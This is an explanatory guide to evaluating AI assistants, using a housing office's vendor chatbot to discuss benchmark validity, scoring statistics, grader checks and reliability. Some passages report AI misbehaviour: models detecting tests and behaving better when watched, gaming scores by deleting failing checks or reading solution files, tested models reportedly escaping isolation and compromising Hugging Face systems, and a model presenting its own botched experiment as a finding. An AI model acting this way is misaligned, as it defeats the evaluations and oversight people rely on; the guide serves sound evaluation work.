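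When a model takes an exam designed for people, details of the exam's design can make its score misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that suit arithmetic by hand, so a model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The easiest way for the housing office to validate its test empirically is to check whether the verdicts agree with expert judgement. Two caseworkers mark 100 of the assistant's answers without seeing the test's verdicts, and the office compares the results. It should also compare the two caseworkers' marks with each other. If they disagree on 20 answers, the agreement between any right-or-wrong scoring method and the two caseworkers can average at most 90 answers out of 100, because the method must contradict one of them on each of the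 20. Checking against expert judgement is essential when a program does the scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate scoring can push evaluators to test abilities that a machine can easily score instead of the ones they care about.

Checking whether test scores predict later performance gives stronger evidence but takes longer. The office could test three vendors' assistants in January, run small pilots, and have caseworkers grade a sample of real answers in April. It would be encouraging if the January and April rankings matched, but with only three assistants this would happen by chance one time in six. The office should therefore also check whether the gaps between the assistants' scores are similar in size.

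A method should also give stable results when something irrelevant changes. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI comparison of four popular software libraries for running benchmarks. The libraries used different prompt wordings and different default values for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Epoch AI adds that people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and temperature they used, which makes such differences hard to explain.

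The office can test the housing assistant by writing the same question several ways. "May I take in a lodger?" and "cousin moving in, do i lose money" should lead to the same rule if the facts are the same. The office also needs pairs of questions in which a change in the facts should change the answer, such as when a resident's income moves from just below a threshold to just above it. Exams written for humans rarely contain either kind of pair.

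### What the review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest check so far of how benchmark makers handle validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

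About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but experts widely agree on only about half of those definitions, so roughly two benchmarks in five had a clear and accepted definition. Experts often disagreed on how to define qualities like harmlessness. Of the definitions given, 61% described a combination of abilities.

The tasks often differed from real work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some tasks constructed for the test, such as fictional conversations. In 12% of the benchmarks, all the items came from data chosen because it was easy to get, and in another 27%, some of them did. Only 17% drew any of their items at random from a defined set. Without random sampling or a similar method, it is hard to say what larger set of questions a score represents.

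About 81% scored answers at least partly by exact matching, which means checking whether the model's answer matches a stored one. This works well for arithmetic but poorly for advice, where a correct answer can take many forms. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

Just over half of the papers (53%) presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. About 35% compared it with other benchmarks on a similar subject, 32% with human performance and 31% with a more realistic setting. These figures cover only what the makers discussed. A benchmark may be invalid even if its paper argues otherwise, or valid even if its paper never raises the subject.

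The reviewers' measurements were only moderately reliable. Two people independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A figure such as 53% could therefore be several points off. Errors of that size wouldn't change the overall finding, since the share of benchmarks that used statistics would be low whether it was 16% or 20%.

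The bigger limitation is that the review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those in specialist journals. It also stopped at 2024, so it doesn't show whether habits have improved since. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, study the companies that build the models and the material they publish at release, where a buyer is most likely to come across a score.

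Based on their findings, Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, with a checklist, asking benchmark makers to define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, sample representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 repeats several checklist items almost word for word, so government evaluators are getting the same advice. For a housing office, error analysis is probably the most useful item for the effort. Reading 25 wrong answers takes an hour, and if 15 of them are wrong because the answer key expected a different date format, the score is a poor measure of how well the system handles housing benefit.

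### Two models that tied on an index and differed at work

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, so it can check whether the index predicts performance on a real job.

In the first round, in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on AI data centres. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch AI then graded the work against the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6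 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports results for newer models. The two models in the title roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch AI's own tasks Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference that nobody would have expected from their index scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

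A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that a model may earn its points on the easier requirements, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of those pieces of work if a person had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A test with a fixed question and a stored answer would rarely reveal this kind of mistake, because the test's author has already designed the experiment.

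Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often calibrate difficulty against earlier AI systems instead of human performance, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests.

The 17-point gap is less precise than it looks. If the November round also had 11 tasks with one attempt at each, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the true difference could be between about 2 and 32 points. Epoch AI also wrote the standard and applied it, and its tasks come from one small research organisation. The result is good evidence against choosing between top models by an index alone, but weak evidence that Fable 5.2 would answer questions about lodgers better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

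### When the model recognises the test

Using a test to predict how a system will behave in real use assumes that it behaves the same way in both. That assumption has become less safe with recent models, which can often detect that they are being tested. Test prompts tend to have tidy wording, invented companies and unusually easy opportunities to misbehave. Evaluators regularly find comments on such signs in models' written reasoning. The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts writes for governments, concluded in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

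This problem is separate from contamination, because a model can recognise a brand-new test as a test. How much it matters depends on the claim. Recognising a chemistry exam doesn't supply the answers, so a high score still shows knowledge. A low score is harder to interpret if the model might have a reason to underperform. The inference is weakest for claims about conduct, such as how often a model would reveal private data or cut corners. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may behave well everywhere, or only when it detects signs that it is being checked, and the score alone doesn't show which.

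Developers have tried suppressing the internal patterns that correspond to a model's suspicion that it is being tested, and in some of these experiments the model then misbehaved more often. This is fairly direct evidence that recognising a test can improve a model's safety score. A model's failure to mention being tested is much weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed, because models don't write down everything that influences their answers.

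Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real past conversations, and can compare the results with a sample of ordinary use. The housing office should do this partly because the vendor's engineers would easily notice a thousand questions arriving from one account in an hour, and could give that account a better model or more computing time. The office can spread the questions over two weeks, send them through the public chat window and mix them with ordinary traffic.

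### How far the defence of benchmarks goes

Sanmi Koyejo, who works at Stanford on finding errors in benchmarks, calls them "a real public good" in Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, but warns that flawed ones can rank weaker models too high and better ones too low. Benchmarks cost little to run, and anyone can repeat them. A housing office could never afford to have its caseworkers grade 30 models by hand, and without published scores it might choose one based on a sales demonstration.

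Benchmarks are cheaper to run than to build. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a member of its benchmarking staff recalls that it used to be almost too easy to make a test on which models started at zero. Makers now have to be cleverer, and they sometimes misjudge what models can already do. He considers that a fair trade-off and suggests comparing the cost of benchmarking with AI companies' revenue, which has also grown. Repeatability is also an advantage, but it doesn't show that a test is valid, just as bathroom scales that always read three kilos too high are repeatable but wrong.

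The most interesting part of the defence is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If scores on quite different tests rise and fall together, they may reflect a general ability that would carry over to new work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out what this argument needs. Benchmarks for the same ability should converge, and the pattern of correlations should also discriminate between abilities. The simplest mathematical model is

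*x* = *λθ* + *e*

where *x* is a model's score on one benchmark, *θ* is its underlying ability, *λ* is how strongly that benchmark reflects the ability, and *e* is everything else that affects the score. If the scores are on a standard scale and two benchmarks each have a *λ* of 0.9, their scores will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, provided that whatever else affects them is unrelated. That condition often fails. Two multiple-choice tests that have both leaked into training data will correlate partly because of the format and the leak.

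A test of a specific ability must also distinguish it from general ability. If mathematics benchmarks correlate as closely with chemistry benchmarks as with one another, they are evidence of general ability but not of a particular talent for mathematics. Epoch AI's results do show some separation near the top. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A buyer who chose a coding assistant by the overall score would pick the wrong one.

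Models that rank close together on even a very good index can perform quite differently on real work. Suppose an index correlates at 0.9 with performance on real work across all models, and work scores have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 points. Among models with the same index score, work scores would still have a standard deviation of almost 9 points. About one in six pairs of such models would differ by 17 points or more. Epoch AI's November result is therefore compatible with an index that predicts well overall. The housing office can use an index to narrow five models to two, but it needs its own questions to choose between those two.

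The other advantage is that results can be compared over time. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. This is strong evidence of progress, on tasks close enough to paid work to be relevant to an employer. But the newer models also had better software around them, so the rise supports a claim about the model and software together. Finding out how much came from the model would require running the old model with the new software.

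### What the vendor's 95% supports

Schwartz and Waters complain that a figure like "11% hallucination rate" rarely comes with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions. The vendor's brochure also leaves out these details.

Suppose the vendor hands over its test. The vendor's staff wrote the 400 questions in full sentences from the city's leaflets. The assistant got 380 right, and the vendor's arithmetic is correct. The office then sorts the questions by topic and compares them with last year's enquiries.

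| Topic | Vendor's questions | Correct | Accuracy | Share of residents' enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and documents | 200 | 198 | 99% | 20% |
| Rent limits and income thresholds | 140 | 133 | 95% | 35% |
| Lodgers and other household changes | 40 | 34 | 85% | 25% |
| Appeals and evictions | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20% |
| All | 400 | 380 | 95% | 100% |

Half of the vendor's questions are on the easiest topic, which makes up only a fifth of what residents ask. If the office weights the accuracy on each topic by that topic's share of residents' questions, the overall result falls to about 89%, just below the 90% that its own phone line achieves. The vendor didn't need to cheat to get 95%, because its staff wrote the questions from the leaflets, which have a lot about opening hours.

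The test also has only 20 questions on appeals and evictions, which is too few to estimate accuracy on those topics precisely from 15 correct answers. Weighting corrects the mix of topics but not the wording. To check whether wording affects accuracy, the office could have caseworkers rewrite 100 of the questions the way residents type them, keeping the facts the same, and run both versions. If the assistant answers 95 of the originals correctly but only 84 of the rewritten ones, the vendor's test has mostly measured how it handles tidily worded questions.

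The office should also ask what the vendor counted. The 95% is the share of answers that were correct, and a resident with a complicated household may need four answers. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 19% of such residents will get at least one wrong answer.

The vendor could defend the narrower claim that, under the rules in force on the test date, the assistant's answers matched the vendor's key on 95% of 400 questions that the vendor's staff wrote from the city's leaflets. That result justifies spending money on the office's own test, but not opening the assistant to residents.

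## Running an automated test and stating its uncertainty

The office can have caseworkers mark the launch test by hand once, but not every time the vendor rewrites a prompt or switches to a newer model. It also wants to check the vendor's 95% figure before assigning any caseworkers to the launch test. For both, it needs an automated test, in which a script sends the questions and a program marks the answers.

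Two documents from 2026 explain how to run an automated test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January, mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or assess AI systems. NIST had not released a final version by early December, and the final version may have a different number, because NIST's newest testing draft is numbered SP 2400-801. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide that builds on the NIST draft and covers elicitation in more depth. The guide assumes that evaluators are using somebody else's benchmark, but nearly all of its steps also apply to an office using its own questions.

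### Designing the protocol

The evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures for a test run: which questions to include, how the script should word and send them, which settings to use, how many times to ask each question and how to mark the answers.

The Network wants evaluators to score every system in a comparison with the same answer key and the same grader. Otherwise, a gap between two vendors' scores may come from differences between their graders. The office couldn't tell this from the scores alone. It would have to have one grader re-mark a sample of both vendors' answers and see whether the gap changes.

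How closely the test conditions must match depends on what the office is comparing. To find out which of two prompts works better, it has to hold everything else constant. When it compares vendors' assistants, however, each vendor should use its own prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can make another refuse or ramble. If only one vendor's assistant produces many refusals or oddly formatted answers, the prompt is the first thing to check.

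Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* is a good example to follow when writing a protocol. The firm publishes its testing parameters, prompt templates, the rules a script uses to extract the answer from a reply, and the instructions for the model that checks answers. The office can fit its own version on two pages. Most of the settings should match those of the live service.

| Setting | Choice for the housing test | Error from a different choice | How the error shows |
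|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | As in the live service | Setting it to zero for tidier results tests a different system. Some variation remains even at zero, partly because of how providers' servers batch requests | Live answers vary more than the test answers did |
| Reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it replies) | As in the live service | More effort usually raises the score, so the test flatters a cheaper live version | Test answers take longer and cost more than live ones |
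| Host | The company that will serve the residents | Another host may limit the length of conversations or store the model's numbers less precisely, which can make the model worse | A few standard questions score well below published results |
| Filters | On | The test misses every question that a filter would block | Refusals turn up in live chats but not in the test logs |
| Internet access | Only what the live assistant has | The model may find the answers online | Transcripts contain searches for the text of a test question |

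### Elicitation without tuning to the test

An evaluator who wants to know the most that a model could do, for instance to judge whether it could help a criminal, keeps adjusting prompts and tools until the score stops rising. The housing office wants typical performance, so it should stop at the configuration that residents will get. It still needs some elicitation, because if the script's wording confuses the assistant, the score will be too low and many answers in the transcripts will be to the wrong questions.

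Refining a prompt on the same questions that later produce the reported score makes that score too high, which the Network describes as one of the most common and damaging mistakes. The prompt comes to fit the quirks of those questions, and the score drops on new ones. The Network suggests splitting the questions into three sets that don't overlap: two to five questions for experimenting by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set while tuning.

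Those shares would suit the office badly because they would leave only 200 to 300 of 1,000 questions for the final score, and a single run of 250 questions is accurate only to about three points either way. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and gives more weight to the absolute size of the sets. An office with a whole year of enquiries can instead tune on the 100 practice questions it has already set aside for the vendor and keep the rest for the score.

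The evaluator should also log every change, including those that didn't help, with the reason for it and its effect on the score. Otherwise, nobody can tell how many attempts came before the final prompt.

### Code, small runs and a secure environment

Bugs in the test script can look like failures of the assistant. Suppose the script cuts off every reply after 1,000 characters. The assistant tends to put appeal deadlines at the end, so the grader marks those answers wrong and the office concludes that the assistant is bad at deadlines. The average score doesn't show the cause, but anyone who read ten raw replies would see that they were cut off.

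Evaluators should start with small runs on part of the data, and move to the full set only when the replies look complete and the scores fall in the expected range. They can also use ready-made software such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, or Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which sends the questions, handles errors and keeps logs.

Version numbers help people tell a change in the test from a change in the system. If a caseworker corrects six entries in the answer key between March and June, a rise of a point or two may not mean the assistant has improved. The Network recommends three-part labels such as 1.2.0, where the first number changes with a redesign, the second with an addition and the third with a bug fix. It also recommends tagging every log as debugging, development or final test, so that people don't later mistake a lucky trial run for the result.

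Models sometimes reach a high score without doing the task. They have looked up benchmark answers online, deleted checks that their code was failing, and read solution files left in the test environment. In the housing office, the assistant might find an answer key saved on a shared drive that its search tool covers. Answers that repeat the key's exact wording would reveal this. Models can also do harm outside the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Anyone who tests a model that can run code should therefore secure the environment first.

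### Checking the grader

A simple rule can mark an answer that has only one correct form, such as an amount in euros. To mark a paragraph of advice about lodgers, the office needs people or another language model with a rubric, a written scale stating what an answer must contain for each mark. A model is much cheaper than two caseworkers, but it makes mistakes and may mark the same answer differently the second time. Running the grader twice on the same 100 answers shows how often its marks change.

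An automated grader can agree closely with human markers and still miss many errors. Suppose the assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The grader passes 98% of the right answers, but it also passes 30% of the wrong ones because they sound plausible. It agrees with the caseworkers on 95% of all answers but misses 30 of the 100 errors. A grader that passed every answer would still agree with them 90% of the time.

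The office should therefore report separately how often the grader passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones. A random sample of 200 answers might contain only 20 wrong ones, too few to measure well how often the grader passes them. To get more, caseworkers can write 50 wrong answers of the kind they fear, such as one that quotes last year's rent limit, and count how many the grader passes.

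The office can then use human marks to correct the automated score. The Network mentions one technique for this, prediction-powered inference. Suppose the grader passes 94% of 2,000 answers. On another 200 answers, which both the grader and the caseworkers mark, the grader passes 188 and the caseworkers pass 184. The grader's pass rate is about two points too high, so the corrected score is 92%. If the grader and the caseworkers disagreed on eight of the 200 answers, the corrected score is accurate to within about 2.9 points either way. The 200 human marks alone would also give 92%, but to within 3.8 points. A slightly biased grader therefore still adds information, provided somebody has measured its bias on a random sample.

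### Reading the transcripts

Someone then has to read what the assistant wrote. The Network advises starting with failed and unusual runs and sorting the failures into types. In the housing test, these might be a misread question, a refusal, an outdated rule, a formatting error or a correct answer marked wrong. If there are thousands of transcripts, a keyword search can find refusals and a language model can look for cheating, though people need to check a sample of the model's findings. The office should also read some of the answers that passed, to find any wrong answers that a lenient grader accepted.

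Reading often turns up mistakes in the answer key. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents deal with simulated customers, researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only the other 26 for its main results. Accuracy was considerably higher on those tasks than on the full set. The models' stated confidence also matched their results better, as one would expect, because a model that is right and sure of it will look overconfident if the key is wrong.

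If the office corrects the answer key after seeing the results and reviews only the answers that counted against the assistant, every correction will raise the score. The office should also review a random sample of the answers that passed, apply each correction to all the systems it has tested, and record the score before and after.

### The fixed set and all such questions

Suppose the office has sent 200 questions to the assistant five times each, and 93% of the 1,000 answers are correct. Does this show that the vendor's claim of 95% is false?

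The uncertainty depends on what the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind, including those not in the test. The best estimate is 93% for both, but the uncertainty is very different.

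Two sorts of variation produce that uncertainty. Some questions are harder than others, so a different 200 would have given a different score (between-question variance). The assistant may also answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next (within-question variance). In this example, the between-question variance is 0.04 and the within-question variance 0.025. The office would get roughly these figures if the assistant always answered 176 of the questions correctly, always got 4 wrong, and got the other 20 right half the time.

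To estimate the variances from real data, the office first works out the share of correct answers, *p*, for each question. The within-question variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the questions, multiplied by 5/4 because there were only five runs. A question that the assistant got right four times out of five contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4, or 0.2. The between-question variance is the variance of the 200 values of *p*, minus a fifth of the within-question variance.

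The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For the fixed set, only the assistant's inconsistency matters, because the questions wouldn't change:

√(0.025 / 1,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 points

For all such questions, the luck of the draw counts too:

√(0.04 / 200 + 0.025 / 1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 points

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it contains the true value about 95 times out of 100. This 95% is unrelated to the vendor's claim of 95% accuracy. On the fixed set, the assistant's accuracy is 93% ± 1.0, or between 92.0% and 94.0%. If the contract promises 95% on these 200 questions, the assistant has failed. For residents' questions in general, the result is 93% ± 2.9, or between 90.1% and 95.9%, so the vendor's claim could still be true.

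People who want a firmer answer tend to run the same test again, which is cheap but hardly helps. With the same two variances, these are the margins for other designs:

| Design | Answers | Margin for the fixed set | Margin for all such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 5 runs each | 1,000 | ± 1.0 | ± 2.9 |
| 200 questions, 50 runs each | 10,000 | ± 0.3 | ± 2.8 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 run each | 1,000 | ± 1.0 | ± 1.6 |
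| 2,000 questions, 1 run each | 2,000 | ± 0.7 | ± 1.1 |

Ten times as many runs narrow the general margin by a tenth of a percentage point. If the score stayed at 93%, running 2,000 questions once would give a conclusive result, because the range would end at 94.1%. Even 1,000 questions would be just enough, with a range ending at 94.6%.

Adding questions takes time, however, because each needs an entry in the answer key. At ten minutes per entry, 1,800 more questions would take 300 hours. The office may not need them, because it requires 90% and the existing range starts at 90.1%. The assistant therefore appears to match the phone line whether or not the brochure is right. The extra work makes sense only if something depends on the 95% figure, such as the price.

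The calculation assumes that the 200 questions are a random sample of what residents ask and that they are independent of one another. If they were 20 enquiries with ten wordings each, the effective sample would be closer to 20 than 200, and the margin would be far wider. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions, so at this level of variation the office would need about 620 for ± 2 points and about 2,500 for ± 1. Evaluators who do this calculation before the test, as the Network recommends, can find out whether the precision they want is feasible.

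Comparing two assistants is somewhat easier if both answer the same questions. Suppose that on 500 questions assistant A gets 93% right and assistant B 90%. If the office treats these as separate tests, the difference is 3 ± 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. If it instead compares the answers question by question, it might find 30 that only A got right and 15 that only B got right. The difference is then 3 ± 2.6 points, so A is probably better. The margin is smaller because the questions that both got right or both got wrong no longer add noise.

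### Mixed models in plain words

Many evaluators calculate one average and one standard error without stating which kind of accuracy they mean. To get the standard error, they divide the standard deviation of the per-question scores by the square root of the number of questions. In the housing example, this gives ± 2.9 for either kind of accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, confirms that this formula is valid for generalised accuracy but gives a much too wide range for accuracy on the fixed benchmark. Counting all 1,000 answers as separate questions would give ± 1.6, which is wrong for both kinds of accuracy.

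Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each AI system has an ability *a* and each question has a difficulty *d*. The chance *p* of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A system with an ability of 2.6 has a 93% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, where *d* is 0. The chance falls to about 65% when the difficulty is 2 and rises to 99% when it is −2. The model is "mixed" because it treats some quantities as fixed unknowns, such as each tested system's ability, and others as random draws from a larger population, such as the questions' difficulties. "Generalised" refers to the logarithm on the left, which keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 100%.

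The researchers applied this to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The GLMM produced similar estimates of generalised accuracy to the simpler methods, with narrower ranges. The study also showed that the choice of target can change how models compare. Some pairs may differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider population of questions, so a leaderboard that ranks them correctly on the benchmark may still be wrong about which model is better.

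The difficulty estimates also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the labels were unreliable. An office that picks "easy" topics for its assistant based on what new caseworkers find easy could therefore pick topics that are hard for the assistant.

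Splitting the variance can also show how two tasks with the same score differ. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which involves judging whether an argument is valid. The models tended to answer any one table question consistently, but some of those questions were much harder than others. The fallacy questions were more similar in difficulty, and the models' answers to each one varied more. A developer could look for what the hard table questions have in common. Inconsistent answers are harder to fix, though asking each question several times and taking the majority answer might help.

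The narrower ranges depend on extra assumptions, usually including one that the questions' difficulty follows a bell curve. If the housing questions fall into two groups, easy ones from the leaflets and much harder ones about appeals, a single bell curve describes them badly and the ranges may be too narrow. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check this. For one assistant and 200 questions, the two square roots above are enough. It is worth having a statistician fit a GLMM when the office has results for many systems on the same questions.

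No formula covers everything that could shift a score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes NIST's concession that the analysis may not account for factors such as the format of the prompt. The ± 2.9 also leaves out the grader's bias, unless the office has corrected for it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the running conditions, the judge and the choice of held-back data as things that can change which agent ranks first. The practical remedy is to vary a few of these on purpose. If three reasonable wordings of the prompt give 93%, 92% and 88%, the office should report all three, because ± 2.9 around any one of them would overstate how much is known.

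### When nothing goes wrong

The usual formula understates uncertainty when a test finds no failures. If the assistant gives no harmful answer in 300 trials, the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero, which wrongly implies certainty that harm could never happen.

Under the rule of three, the true failure rate is unlikely to be higher than about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. With 300 trials, that limit is 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the office can rule out anything above 1% with 95% confidence.

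The test can't rule out a harmful-answer rate of 0.5%, which would mean 15 harmful answers a year if the office receives 3,000 high-stakes questions. To lower the upper limit on that rate to 0.1%, the office would need 3,000 trials without a single harmful answer. With the housing plan's 500 high-stakes questions, the limit would be 0.6% if there are no harmful answers and just under 1% if there is one.

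Repeated runs don't count as separate trials here. Sixty questions asked five times each also produce 300 answers, but an assistant that answers those 60 correctly every time may still fail on a new one. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, the office has only 60 trials, and the limit is 5%. The rule also applies only to the kind of question in the test.

### Reliability over repeated use

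Running the same questions more times barely improves the precision of the average, but it shows whether residents can depend on the answer. Suppose eight residents separately ask the same question, picked at random from the 200. If the assistant had a 93% chance of answering each question correctly, all eight would get a correct answer only 56% of the time. In the example above, the average is also 93%, but the assistant always gets 176 questions right and gets another 20 right only some of the time, so all eight would get a correct answer about 88% of the time.

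The same calculation matters more for agents, because they take actions as well as answering questions. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each attempt has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Developers sometimes report the chance of at least one success in several attempts (pass@k) instead, which for this agent is over 99.99% with eight attempts. Pass@k is a fair measure if somebody can check the results and keep a good one, as a programmer can with code, but not if a single failure can do harm, as when an agent wrongly cancels a resident's benefit claim.

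Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this so far. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 clean airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded every task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked the models how confident they were.

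The consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. The housing assistant would score about 0.90. An agent that failed every run would score 1, so the score means little without the accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had become much more accurate over two years but only slightly more reliable. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under the same conditions. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled failing tools well but were more sensitive to changes in wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

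Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA their discrimination, the ability to tell their successes from their failures, had not improved, and in some of the newest models it was worse. Discrimination matters if the office wants to send doubtful cases to a caseworker. An assistant that reports 93% confidence in every answer and is right 93% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the office can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

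The most recent models broke the rules less often than earlier ones, and most of their breaches were of low or moderate severity. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score for the same reason that the housing plan has a separate threshold for harmful errors.

The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and it relied on a language model to judge safety violations. The newest models it tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been overtaken, so a buyer should measure the current version instead of assuming that it has the same problem. The researchers also acknowledge that other scoring formulas would be reasonable.

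In their comment to NIST, the Princeton researchers object that the draft of AI 800-2 treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They are right about agents that act by themselves, because you can't tell from one run whether a success was luck. An office that only wants to estimate average accuracy across a year of enquiries is better served by NIST's view, and should spend the money on more questions. A sensible compromise is to run every question once and a random 100 of them five times.

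How consistent an AI system must be depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. If a caseworker reads each draft reply before it goes out, correcting the assistant's inconsistent answers takes a few minutes. If the vendor's next update lets the assistant change residents' records directly, the same inconsistency leads to a series of wrong decisions. The office would then have to test again, with several runs per task and a separate limit for actions that nobody can undo.

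## Testing with people and in real use

The housing assistant can pass every automated test in the office's plan before any resident has used it. A trial led by the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, illustrates the risk. Nearly 1,300 members of the British public read short medical scenarios and had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home.

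The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. Many people left out important details, and many didn't settle on the right condition even when the model had mentioned it. Tests with medical exam questions and simulated patients had not predicted these failures.

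All three models date from 2024, so the 35% figure is a poor guide to current chatbots. But even a better model depends on what people tell it. An assistant that knows every rule will still give the wrong amount if a resident doesn't mention the lodger.

### Five designs, from least to most exposure

An organisation can bring people in gradually, starting with tests in which nobody can lose anything.

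| Design | Question it answers | Main cost | Who bears the risk | What can bias it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted field test: people work through set tasks | Can people get what they need from the system? | Recruiting testers and reading their conversations | Almost nobody, because nothing real depends on the answers | Testers have nothing at stake and may be more patient or skilled than real users |
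| Silent running: the system answers real enquiries, but only evaluators see the answers | How good are its answers to today's enquiries? | Staff time to mark the hidden answers | Nobody acts on the answers, though the vendor may see personal data | The enquirer can't react, so the test covers little beyond the first message |
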